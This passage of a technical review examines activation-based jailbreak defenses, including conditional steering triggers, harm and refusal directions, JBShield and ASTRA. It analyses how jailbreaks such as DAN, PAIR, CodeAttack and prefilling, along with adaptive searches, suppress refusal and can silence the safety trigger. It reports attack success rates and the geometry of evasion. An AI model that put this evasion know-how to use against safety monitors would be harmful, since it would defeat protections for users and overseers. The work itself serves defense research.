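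Another remedy follows from Wang and colleagues' finding that models can label prompts correctly when asked. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a short text after the user's prompt before the probe reads the activations. On a Llama model, a version called "intent" raised the probe's AUC on malicious prompts from HarmBench, a dataset left out of its training, from 0.809 to 0.911. The average over nine such datasets rose from 0.897 to 0.936. On a Qwen model, the average rose only from 0.942 to 0.947. Another version, "reflect", lowered the Llama model's AUC from 0.828 to 0.634 on Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password. The added text is easy to try, but a defender would have to test its wording on each model.

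### Other languages

A harmful request in a language with little training data can get past both the trigger and the model's own refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, translated prompts into 23 languages and tested three models. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common on the web, such as English and German, but 43.9% in languages rare on the web, such as Swahili and Khmer. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, distinguishes two possible causes, failing to detect the harm and detecting it without refusing.

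Aziz and colleagues found that a harm direction computed from common languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in rare ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most cases. But harmful prompts scored lower in the rare languages, so a threshold set on common languages could miss them. They recalibrated a trigger with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, adding the harm direction when it fired and removing the direction when it did not. With this trigger, the refusal rate in the rare languages was 54.5 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

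CAST, given the same examples, reached a gap of 33.6 points between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, mainly because it refused too few harmful ones. The undefended models refused 43.9% of harmful and 9.8% of harmless prompts in these languages, a gap of 34.1 points, so CAST did not improve on them.

Balani and Panda object that Aziz and colleagues' harmless prompts were too easy to tell from harmful ones. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. With harmless prompts from Alpaca, the AUC on Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. With harmless prompts from XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, it stayed at 0.993 in French but fell to 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. Results on a second model were similar.

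Poor translation could explain part of the drop in AUC. Many XSTest prompts are harmless only because an English word such as "kill" has two senses, and a literal translation may lose the harmless one. Balani and Panda checked quality by translating the prompts back into English. The Telugu translations scored about as well as the Vietnamese ones, yet the probe's AUC fell by 0.208 on Telugu and only 0.019 on Vietnamese. But the check measures overlap in wording, so it could miss a changed meaning. Their test of the probe is also lenient in one respect, because the probe was trained on the English originals of the test prompts.

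If they are right, recalibration has a limit. Lowering the threshold for Amharic would catch more harmful requests, but at an AUC of 0.561 the trigger would fire on harmless lookalikes almost as often as on harmful ones.

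## Whether harm and refusal are one representation or two

A trigger that detects harm accurately may use a different part of the activation from the part that makes the model refuse. The reading direction best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the steering direction makes the model refuse when a defense adds it to the activation. If the model uses one representation for both harm and refusal, a single change to a prompt could hide the harm from the trigger and weaken the model's own refusal.

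### Why the best detector can be a poor steering vector

Researchers judge a reading direction w by whether the score w·h is high for activations h from harmful prompts and low for those from harmless ones. They judge a steering direction v by what the model does after they add αv to the activations. A vector can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

Suppose the average harmful activation exceeds the average harmless one by 2 in the first entry and by 1 in the second, so the difference of means is (2, 1). Within each group, the standard deviation is 2 for the first entry and 0.5 for the second. The second entry separates the groups better because it varies much less. The best linear detector in this case, the Fisher discriminant, divides each entry of the difference by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). If both groups follow bell curves and the entries vary independently,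 this detector has an AUC of 0.94, while the difference of means has an AUC of 0.81.

The detector puts nearly all its weight on the second entry. If refusal in later layers depends mainly on the first entry, adding the detector's direction will have little effect on refusal. Adding (2, 1) moves an activation from the harmless average to the harmful average in both entries.

With thousands of entries, the Fisher discriminant is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within the groups. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the two:

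w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, w_λ turns from the detector toward the plain difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions on three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, setting the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

The best detectors reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means.

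*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a split between refusals and wrong answers. The difference of means had 96% of its length in the plane where activations for wrong answers varied most, compared with 47% for the probe's direction.

### Comparing two directions

Cosine similarity is the quickest way to compare the harm and refusal directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. A cosine of 0.16 is ten times as large, but the directions are still 81 degrees apart.

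Unrelated directions can have larger cosines by chance where activations vary along only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, estimated that activations at the token where a model commits to its reply have about 8 to 15 effective dimensions on each of four models. On one of them, unrelated directions at that token could reach a cosine of 0.41 by chance.

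A causal test measures how a direction affects the model's behavior. The researcher adds the direction to harmless prompts and counts refusals, removes it from harmful prompts and counts answers, then repeats both steps with a random direction of the same size. The results can differ from what cosine similarity suggests. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the probe's direction and the direction of a single learned feature had a cosine similarity of 0.16, but their effects on the model's behavior were indistinguishable.

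### Two token positions, two directions

The best-known evidence that harm and refusal are separate representations comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025, not the group behind AdaSteer). They noticed that chat models refuse harmful instructions much less often without the formatting tokens that normally follow the instruction. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has already processed the request.

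They therefore compared the activation at the last token of the instruction with the activation at the last formatting token before the reply. At each position they formed one cluster from refused harmful prompts and another from answered harmless prompts, then checked which cluster was nearer to the prompts that the model had mishandled. At the instruction token, harmful prompts that the model had answered were nearer to the refused harmful cluster. At the formatting token, these prompts were nearer to the answered harmless cluster. The activation at the instruction token seems to reflect what the user asked for, and the activation at the formatting token what the model is about to do.

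The harmfulness direction is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests at the instruction token, and the refusal direction comes from the later position. On Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish them.

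Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal with a "reply inversion task". After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer.

| Request | Normal answer | With harmfulness direction changed | With refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

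Adding the harmfulness direction made the model call a harmless request harmful. Adding the refusal direction pushed it toward "No" whatever the request was.

The two directions clearly have different effects, but the test is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a typical refusal word, so a push toward refusal words would produce it whether or not that judgment changed. In the comments on their post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by producing refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

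They also found that some jailbreak prompts reduced the refusal signal while the activation at the instruction token still looked harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. This work led to Latent Guard, the monitor that Mishra and colleagues later tested. Latent Guard was right 75% of the time on persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

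*HARC* (2026) extracts the two directions the same way on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, from harmful and harmless prompts at the two token positions. It reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the reply begins, which is less encouraging for a harm trigger than Zhao and colleagues' result. *HARC* then fine-tunes the model to tie the directions together, so that when it recognizes harm it also refuses.

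### Exceptions across four models

In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson extended the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harmfulness direction came from matched harmful and harmless requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. It separated the two groups by about five standard deviations and had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction, which was taken from a later token.

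But the cosine depends heavily on where the refusal direction comes from. When Reblitz-Richardson computed both directions at the instruction token, the cosine rose to 0.977. The paper acknowledges that this figure is close to tautological, because the two directions come from overlapping comparisons. With a refusal direction taken from within the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49. A defender who computes both vectors at the instruction token may end up with two nearly identical vectors, even on a model where harm and refusal look separate when measured elsewhere.

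Separate directions can still depend on each other. To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests and swapped one request's activation for its partner's, but only along a set of up to 16 directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. The table gives the share of the effect of swapping the whole activation that this partial swap reproduced, both for the refusal signal and for a signal that tracks the model's moral judgments. It also gives the share for refusal when only the harm direction was swapped.

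| Model | Refusal, moral directions | Moral judgment, moral directions | Refusal, harm direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, moral content beyond harm contributed to moral judgment but not to refusal. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but lowered accuracy on moral judgments only from 75% to 73%. These results are consistent with the model forming a representation of harm that refusal draws on, which would make the two distinct but connected.

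Llama-3.1-8B is the exception because its refusal depended on moral content about as broadly as its moral judgment did. Removing the refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60.4%, while removing random directions left it at 74.7%. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but with only 19 pairs the result was indeterminate. GPT-OSS is missing from the table because Reblitz-Richardson did not run this swap on it, so the claim that its refusal depends on harm is based on the cosines.

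The OLMo result rests on only 42 pairs, and the model refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a separate test, so the experiment is better evidence about an internal signal than about behavior. The attempt to repeat the reply inversion result had mixed results. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies on Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter run that matched the strength of the push to that of a random direction.

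*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reaches a similar view from tests on politically sensitive questions. In those tests, how far detection and refusal separate in behavior depends on the architecture, so a defender can't safely assume that the finding from one model holds for another.

### Detection without control

Bosco and Srinivasan's probe direction detected harm but did not control refusal. It is the most direct example for conditional steering because it served as a working trigger. They found a second case in Falcon-Mamba-7B, where the step size, which sets how much each token adds to the model's running state, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 1.00. Holding the step size constant did not change refusal.

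The probe differs from Bosco and Srinivasan's steering vector in two ways. The probe is a trained classifier while the vector is a difference of means, and they come from different harmless prompts. Sadeghi and Becker's experiments suggest that the difference in method alone can produce such a gap, but Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied a different kind of refusal, in which Gemma 2 2B should decline to answer questions about invented places and treaties but often makes something up. A probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onward. Adding the difference of means from the same kind of activations made the model refuse less instead of more.

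The steering direction was the model's output weights for words that typically open a refusal, minus the weights for words that typically open a compliant answer. Its cosine with a detection direction built similarly was 0.12, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. The steering direction's cosine with the difference of means was −0.06.

Their second case concerns the formatting marks that Gemma 2 2B normally wraps around its JSON output. A single direction both separated wrapped output from clean output and, when added, removed the marks from every reply. A direction computed from activations for the same behavior was almost perpendicular to it. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine between separately built directions does not predict whether steering will work. The steering direction's ability to detect the behavior was a better predictor. The formatting direction detected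 its behavior with an AUC near 1, and the refusal direction with an AUC of about 0.7.

The cosine misleads partly because many directions can detect the same thing. Two of their detectors had AUCs near 1 but a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise found that, for personal values on Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines between probes and steering directions were no higher than chance.

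These results carry over to harm only loosely. Declining to describe an invented treaty is different from declining to help with malware, and a refusal direction made from chosen words may differ from one made from harmful and harmless prompts. Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction, and refusals of subtly invented facts rose from 13% to 60%. It is hard to judge how much the rotation helped, because they did not run the unrotated direction on the same questions, and in a smaller trial of 20 the unrotated direction did nearly as well as the rotated one (85% against 90%).

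### Refusal as a cone

The comparisons so far assume one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole regions of them. They used gradient descent to search for vectors that made the model refuse harmless prompts when added and answer harmful ones when removed, with little effect on ordinary replies. Then they extended the search to sets of perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N and required every combination

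λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λ ≥ 0

to have the same properties. These combinations form a cone. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) and every other vector without a negative entry. Adding b₁ or b₂ produces refusal, although their cosine is 0.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 vectors from it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried, though more of the sampled vectors were weak in the higher-dimensional cones. Larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension.

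They also showed that perpendicular directions can affect each other. On Gemma 2 2B, removing one refusal direction in earlier layers weakened the model's activation along a second, perpendicular one in later layers, because each layer computes its update from activations that have already changed. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions still met this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction removed led to more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference of means.

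A low cosine similarity between the harm direction and one refusal direction is weaker evidence that harm and refusal are represented separately if refusal occupies a cone of directions, because the harm direction could lie elsewhere in that cone. Adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction makes models refuse, which meets one of the two requirements for belonging to such a cone.

Harm may not be a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* found that the directions for different kinds of harm in Olmo 3 7B lie in a shared, structured region but do not converge on a single direction. Joad and colleagues found that refusal directions also differ by category, so harm and refusal differ in this respect only by degree.

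### The case for one shared direction

The standard method uses one vector to represent both harm and refusal. Arditi and colleagues took the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and the resulting vector also controls refusal. They selected it for its effect on refusal, but every candidate came from the same two sets of prompts. Some defenses reuse their trigger's directions for steering, and others derive the trigger and steering directions from overlapping examples.

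| Defense | What the trigger or score comes from | What the steering vector comes from |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | Harmful prompts and everyday tasks | Refusing and compliant openings on everyday tasks |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous | Harmful prompts and everyday tasks |
| AdaSteer | Harmful prompts refused, harmful prompts answered, harmless prompts answered | The same three groups |
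| JBShield | Toxic and jailbreak concepts | The same two concepts |

JBShield's low attack success rate shows that a shared set of directions can work against known jailbreaks. Of these defenses, CAST derives its two vectors from the most dissimilar sets of examples, but both vectors could still depend on the same underlying representation.

Although their probe failed, Bosco and Srinivasan also found evidence for a shared direction. They took a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, computed as a difference of means, and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba's activation space. Removing it raised the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers from 10.5% to 44.0%, while removing a random direction gave 9.0%. In a separate test on a kind of harm that neither detector had seen, a direction transferred this way caught 74.2% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 62.8% for a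 direction computed from a few labeled examples in Falcon-Mamba itself. A difference of means can therefore work as both a steering vector and a usable detector, even if it isn't the best detector.

Sadeghi and Becker's third concept is the closest to refusal. They looked for a direction that makes a model say it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. On questions where the model's wrong answers were unstable, adding the best probe's direction raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 28 percentage points on Qwen and 18 on Gemma, while adding the difference of means raised it by 30 and 18. The gap was clear only on Llama, where the probe's direction added 32 points and the difference of means added 44. Sadeghi and Becker also used the probe as a trigger for the difference of means. On Llama, this cut the loss of correct answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the gain, but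 this benefit comes from having a trigger and would not require the two directions to differ.

Readings along two directions can rise and fall together even when the directions differ. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness and had people and language models check that the aim stayed the same. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Among the 344 requests that it refused when blunt but answered in some softer form, the harm reading fell by 3.8 standard deviations (computed on harmless prompts). The reading along the refusal direction showed the same pattern.

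Karne's result is consistent with the reply inversion test, because weakening a representation of harm that refusal draws on would lower both readings. But it limits how far Zhao and colleagues' jailbreak result generalizes. They found that the harm reading stayed high for some jailbreaks while the refusal signal dropped, whereas both readings fell in Karne's test, which softened only the wording of the request.

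## The argument that a shared representation makes both parts fail

A trigger is only a backup for the model's own refusal if it still fires when that refusal breaks down. There is an argument that it often won't:

1. The trigger reads the refusal direction, or something closely tied to it.
2. A successful jailbreak lowers the activation along the refusal direction.
3. The change that makes the model comply therefore also lowers the trigger score until the trigger is silent.
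4. A hard trigger that is silent adds no refusal, so the user gets the unsteered model's harmful answer.

If the four steps above hold, every successful jailbreak also keeps the trigger from firing, so one change to the input defeats both parts. This coupled failure would fill the gap in Mitra's corollary from *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, which gives no reason to expect useful answers to the inputs that a trigger misses.

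The first three steps are claims about how models behave, and the evidence on each is mixed. The fourth step holds for any hard trigger, but some defenses don't use one.

### How much correlated errors cost

Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful prompts, a trigger misses 50 and the unsteered model would answer 100. Only the prompts in both groups are evasions.

| How the two errors relate | Prompts in both groups | Evasion rate |
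|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 | 0% |
| They are independent | 5 | 0.5% |
| They are fully coupled | 50 | 5% |

Under full coupling, the model answers every prompt that the trigger misses, so evasion is ten times as common as under independence. If steering always works when the trigger fires, the defense cuts attack success from 10% to 0.5% under independence and to 5% under full coupling. So even a fully coupled trigger would stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed in this example.

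Most real cases should fall in between. With a miss rate m, a compliance rate c and a correlation φ between the two errors,

evasion rate = mc + φ √(m(1 − m) c(1 − c))

For m = 0.05 and c = 0.10, the square root is about 0.065. A correlation of 0.1 gives an evasion rate of 1.2%, more than double the 0.5% expected under independence, and a correlation of 0.2 gives 1.8%. With these rates, the correlation can be at most about 0.69, in the fully coupled case. Even a weak correlation therefore makes the product of the two error rates a poor estimate of the evasion rate.

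This arithmetic applies to a fixed set of prompts. An attacker who adapts to the defense keeps changing the prompt until both parts fail, so the defense's strength against that attacker depends on how hard such a prompt is to find.

### Whether the trigger reads the refusal direction

Few published triggers measure the refusal direction itself. Lee and colleagues built CAST's condition vector and refusal vector from different examples, and the direction of Bosco and Srinivasan's probe detected harm but did not control refusal. Harm and refusal often have separate directions when researchers measure them at different tokens, as described in the previous section.

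JBShield comes closest to meeting the condition. It uses its toxic concept in both the trigger and the steering, and it derives that concept from nearly the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts that Arditi and colleagues used for the refusal direction. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies often called the shift from harmless to harmful activations the "refusal direction", and they propose that this shift represents the toxic concept.

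The overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked around layer 12 and fell close to zero between about layers 20 and 28. At layer 12, the two directions and their counterparts measured on the reply's tokens were all nearly the same. A trigger that reads a middle layer of this model would probably measure harm and refusal together, even if it was designed to measure only one of them, while a trigger at layer 27 could measure them separately.

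### Whether jailbreaks lower the refusal reading

There is good evidence that many jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an automated search adds to a request, do so. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), summarizing that work, adds that the suffixes redirect attention in the parts of the model that contribute to refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction drops markedly when the prompt is a jailbreak. Karne's softened requests lowered both the harm reading and the refusal reading.

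But jailbreaks don't all work this way. Chua and colleagues measured both readings for three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The first three columns below give their results at layer 27. The last two columns give what we would expect from a trigger that read only one of the directions at that layer.

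| Jailbreak | Harm reading | Refusal reading | Trigger on harm | Trigger on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Stays high | Falls | Fires | Silent |
| PAIR | Falls | Stays high | Silent | Fires |
| CodeAttack | Falls | Falls | Silent | Silent |

Only CodeAttack would evade both a trigger that measures refusal and one that measures harm. DAN fits the argument if the trigger measures refusal, but a trigger that measures harm would detect it. PAIR is harder to explain, because the model complied even though its activation along the refusal direction was high. Either the refusal reading at that layer and token doesn't determine what the model does, or PAIR works through something that neither direction captures.

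The same paper includes CAST as a baseline, which provides a small test of this argument on a conditional defense. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST reduced attack success from 47.0% to 37.3% for PAIR and from 65.5% to 48.8% for PAP, a method that rewrites requests persuasively, but only from 35.0% to 34.3% for CodeAttack. CAST also made the least difference against CodeAttack on Qwen-2.5-7B (41.7% to 40.2%). This pattern is consistent with coupled failure, but the evidence is weak because CAST did little against any of the attacks on Qwen, and the results don't distinguish a trigger that didn't fire from steering that failed.

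#### Coupling the two on purpose

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful requests raise the harm and refusal readings together, and the models became harder to jailbreak. Average attack success over four jailbreak methods fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B, a reduction of about 4.7 times on each. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama. If a shared representation were a weakness in itself, tying harm and refusal more closely together should have made the models easier to jailbreak.

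The likely reason is that an attack on the original models could succeed by lowering only the refusal reading or only the harm reading. After the fine-tuning, recognizing the harm is usually enough to produce a refusal, so an attack has to lower both readings. The gain was smallest for CodeAttack, which already lowered both. Its success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama, and its activations still clustered with those of harmless prompts.

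This work changed the model's own refusal and involved no trigger, so it bears on the argument only indirectly. Chua and colleagues also did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the coupling, which are the main threat the argument raises. Their results do show that a shared representation can be an advantage against attacks not designed to target it.

### Whether the same change silences the trigger

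Even if a jailbreak weakens refusal, the trigger may still fire. Zhang and colleagues built JBShield on that expectation after finding that the model still represents the harm in a jailbreak prompt.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives a sharper example, from a study of prefilling on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Prefilling, where the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, made the model comply, but a monitor that read the harm representation still caught 100% of the attacked prompts with no false alarms. Adding the harm direction to the activations brought refusal of harmful requests back to between 71% and 83% at the best settings, but the model then also refused 40% to 50% of harmless requests. The same representation therefore worked as a detector even though it failed as a steering vector. Here too, the attack was not designed to lower the monitor's reading.

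#### How far an input has to move

The argument conflates whether the two directions coincide with how far the activation must fall along each one. A toy case helps separate them. Suppose the model stops refusing when the activation falls by 4 along the refusal direction, and the trigger stops firing when the activation falls by 2 along the trigger's direction. We want the shortest shift of the activation that does both.

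If the two directions are the same, a shift of 4 is enough, because it also lowers the trigger score by 4, which is more than the 2 required.

If the refusal and trigger directions are perpendicular, say (1, 0) and (0, 1), the shift has to be (−4, −2), which has length √20 ≈ 4.47.

If the cosine between the two directions is −0.5, the trigger's direction is (−0.5, 0.87). Moving by (−4, 0) makes the model comply but raises the trigger score by 2. To also lower the score by 2 overall, the shift must be (−4, −4.62), which has length 6.11.

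For a cosine ρ below 0.5, the shortest shift in this example is √((4² + 2² − 2·4·2·ρ) / (1 − ρ²)). At 0.5 and above, it is 4, because the shortest shift that lowers refusal by 4 also lowers the trigger score by at least 2.

| Cosine between the directions | Shortest shift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.16 | 4.23 |
| 0 | 4.47 |
| −0.5 | 6.11 |
| −0.9 | 13.46 |

Both parts can fail together even if their directions differ. In this example, at any cosine of 0.5 or more, the change that wins compliance also keeps the trigger from firing. Perpendicular directions add only 12% to the distance an attack must cover. Building the trigger from a separate representation should therefore stop jailbreaks that only weaken refusal, but it gives little protection against someone who targets both parts. Directions that oppose each other would give real protection, but the cosines that researchers have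 measured between harm and refusal are mostly small and positive.

How far the refusal reading and the trigger score each have to fall matters as much as the angle between their directions. If the directions coincide but the trigger score has to fall by 6 instead of 2, a prompt that moves the activation by 4 along them gets the model to comply, but the trigger still fires. A jailbreak tuned only to win compliance would tend to stop there, and the defense would catch it even though both parts depend on one direction. So whether lowering the refusal reading also keeps the trigger from firing depends on where the defender sets the threshold, as well as on what the trigger reads.

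#### What the toy leaves out

The main omission is that an attacker can change activations only by changing text, and text can produce only some activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved a strong version of this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the activations they can produce are separate points. Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation, and the probability that the result is exactly another of these points is zero. The proof covers vectors made by subtracting means, the usual kind, and assumes smooth activation functions and ordinary random initialization before training. They also tried to recover matching prompts from steered activations on three models and found none.

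The shortest shift in the table is therefore the distance for someone who can edit activations, and almost certainly no prompt produces exactly that shift. This is a reason for caution about *Beyond Surface Alignment*. *Beyond Surface Alignment* treats removing the refusal direction from the activations as a simulation of the worst a jailbreak can do, but there may be no prompt that can produce the resulting state.

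The theorem doesn't rule out evasion, though. It is about whether a prompt can produce one exact activation, but evasion only requires an activation anywhere in a region where the trigger score is low enough and the model no longer refuses. That region contains infinitely many points, and some prompts may land in it. The proof doesn't establish how close a prompt's activation can come to a steered one, so we need experiments to find out how often prompts land in the region.

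The toy model also doesn't represent the request itself, so it can't distinguish an evasion from a rewording that removes the harm. It treats refusal as a single number at one layer, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions can each produce refusal. If some of them stay active, a fall of 4 along one won't be enough to prevent refusal.

### Defenses without a hard switch

The last step of the argument, that a trigger adds no refusal when it does not fire, follows from the definition of a hard trigger. Coupling the two parts through a shared representation can also defeat graded defenses such as AlphaSteer, but their steering weakens gradually instead of stopping at a threshold.

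A graded trigger, whose steering fades out as the score falls, is not necessarily better than a hard one. In the earlier example, the directions coincide, the model stops refusing after a fall of 4, and the trigger score runs out after a fall of 6. A hard trigger with strong steering holds until the shift reaches 6. A graded trigger that adds 1 unit of refusal for every unit of remaining score fails sooner, once the shift passes 5. At 5, the prompt is 1 unit past the point where the model stops refusing, and the steering adds back exactly 1.

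Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, tested a graded defense that takes sharing to its limit. Their method, ASTRA, protects vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, from images that an attacker has altered to cause a jailbreak. It has one vector v, which points toward harmful responses, and uses it both to measure the activation and to correct it:

h′ = h − α · max(cos(h − h₀, v), 0) · |h| · v/|v|

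Here h₀ is an average activation over many inputs. Subtracting it first keeps the offset that all inputs share from dominating the angle, as it did in CAST's raw cosine. The method removes more of v when the activation aligns more strongly with v, and removes nothing when the activation is perpendicular to v or points away from it.

The attacker then sees everything, including v, h₀ and α, and alters new images to attack the defended model. The ranges below cover four limits on how much the attacker can change an image.

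| Model | Attack success, no defense | ASTRA, images tuned on the undefended model | ASTRA, images tuned on the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 45–54% | 9–15% | 14–25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67–76% | 5–18% | 58–69% |

The defense lost a little of its effect on MiniGPT-4 but remained useful, while on Qwen2-VL it lost nearly all of its effect. LLaVA-v1.5 was in between, with an attack success rate of 30% to 35% for the adaptive attack, compared with 52% to 56% for the undefended model. A defense that uses one vector in both roles can therefore collapse, but doesn't always. This is only suggestive evidence of coupled failure, because the attack success rates don't show whether the Qwen2-VL images worked by lowering the measured alignment or by overpowering the correction.

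### A test on JBShield

The most direct test is in *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, May 2026). JBShield suits this test because its trigger and steering share a vector. Derya and Sunar attacked it on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, using an automated search that had full access to the model and the defense. They also tried to defeat the trigger and the steering separately, which makes the test useful.

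An attack counted as a success if a judge model rated the answer harmful and JBShield had not flagged the prompt. The search did not always return a candidate input, and the published rates count only the requests for which it did. The last column of the table gives the results with the same denominator.

| Inputs that | Candidates | Toxic score over threshold | Jailbreak score over threshold | Published success rate | Successes per 100 requests |
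|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only weakened refusal | 98 | 92.8% | 100% | 6.1% | 6 |
| Only lowered the jailbreak score | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Only lowered the toxic score | 94 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 47 |
| Lowered the toxic score and weakened refusal | 88 | 0% | 100% | 53.4% | 47 |

#### Weakening refusal rarely silenced the trigger

Almost all of the inputs in the first row set off the trigger, although the argument implies that they should have evaded it because they had weakened refusal. The toxic score stayed above its threshold for 91 of the 98, and 6 of the other 7 produced an undetected harmful answer. Derya and Sunar repeated the experiment with refusal directions from other layers and on a second set of requests, and the success rate was between 1.0% and 3.0% each time.

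So the third step fails on the defense that comes closest to satisfying the first. The toy case suggests two explanations. The toxic concept and refusal vectors may point in sufficiently different directions on this model, or they may be close together but the toxic score has further to fall. The paper does not report the cosine between the two vectors, which would help decide between them.

#### Silencing the trigger often weakened refusal

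The results in the other direction are more favorable to the argument. Half of the inputs from the search designed only to lower the toxic score got harmful answers. If the toxic score were unrelated to refusal, the model should have kept refusing most of them.

The second row is a rough control. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores are over their thresholds, so lowering the jailbreak score alone got all 100 inputs past the detector, but none of them got a harmful answer. The model evidently complies because of something about lowering the toxic score in particular, not because the prompt got past the detector.

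The control is imperfect because the jailbreak score was easy to lower, so those inputs had changed much less when the search stopped. Larger changes to an input might weaken refusal whichever score they affect. We also don't know how often Llama-3-8B would have answered the original requests, although its safety training presumably makes it refuse most of them.

With those reservations, the dependence seems to run one way. Lowering the harm reading tends to lower refusal too, but lowering refusal leaves the harm reading mostly intact. This matches the previous section, where harm and refusal are distinct and refusal depends on harm. It also means that the argument has its steps in the wrong order, at least for this model, because silencing the trigger does more to win compliance than winning compliance does to silence the trigger.

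The dependence is far from complete, since the other half of the inputs that evaded the trigger did not lead to a harmful answer. Some of the responses were probably refusals and others may have been garbled or off-topic, but the results don't include a breakdown. Counting missed detections alone would have given 94 evasions instead of 47.

#### Doing both added little

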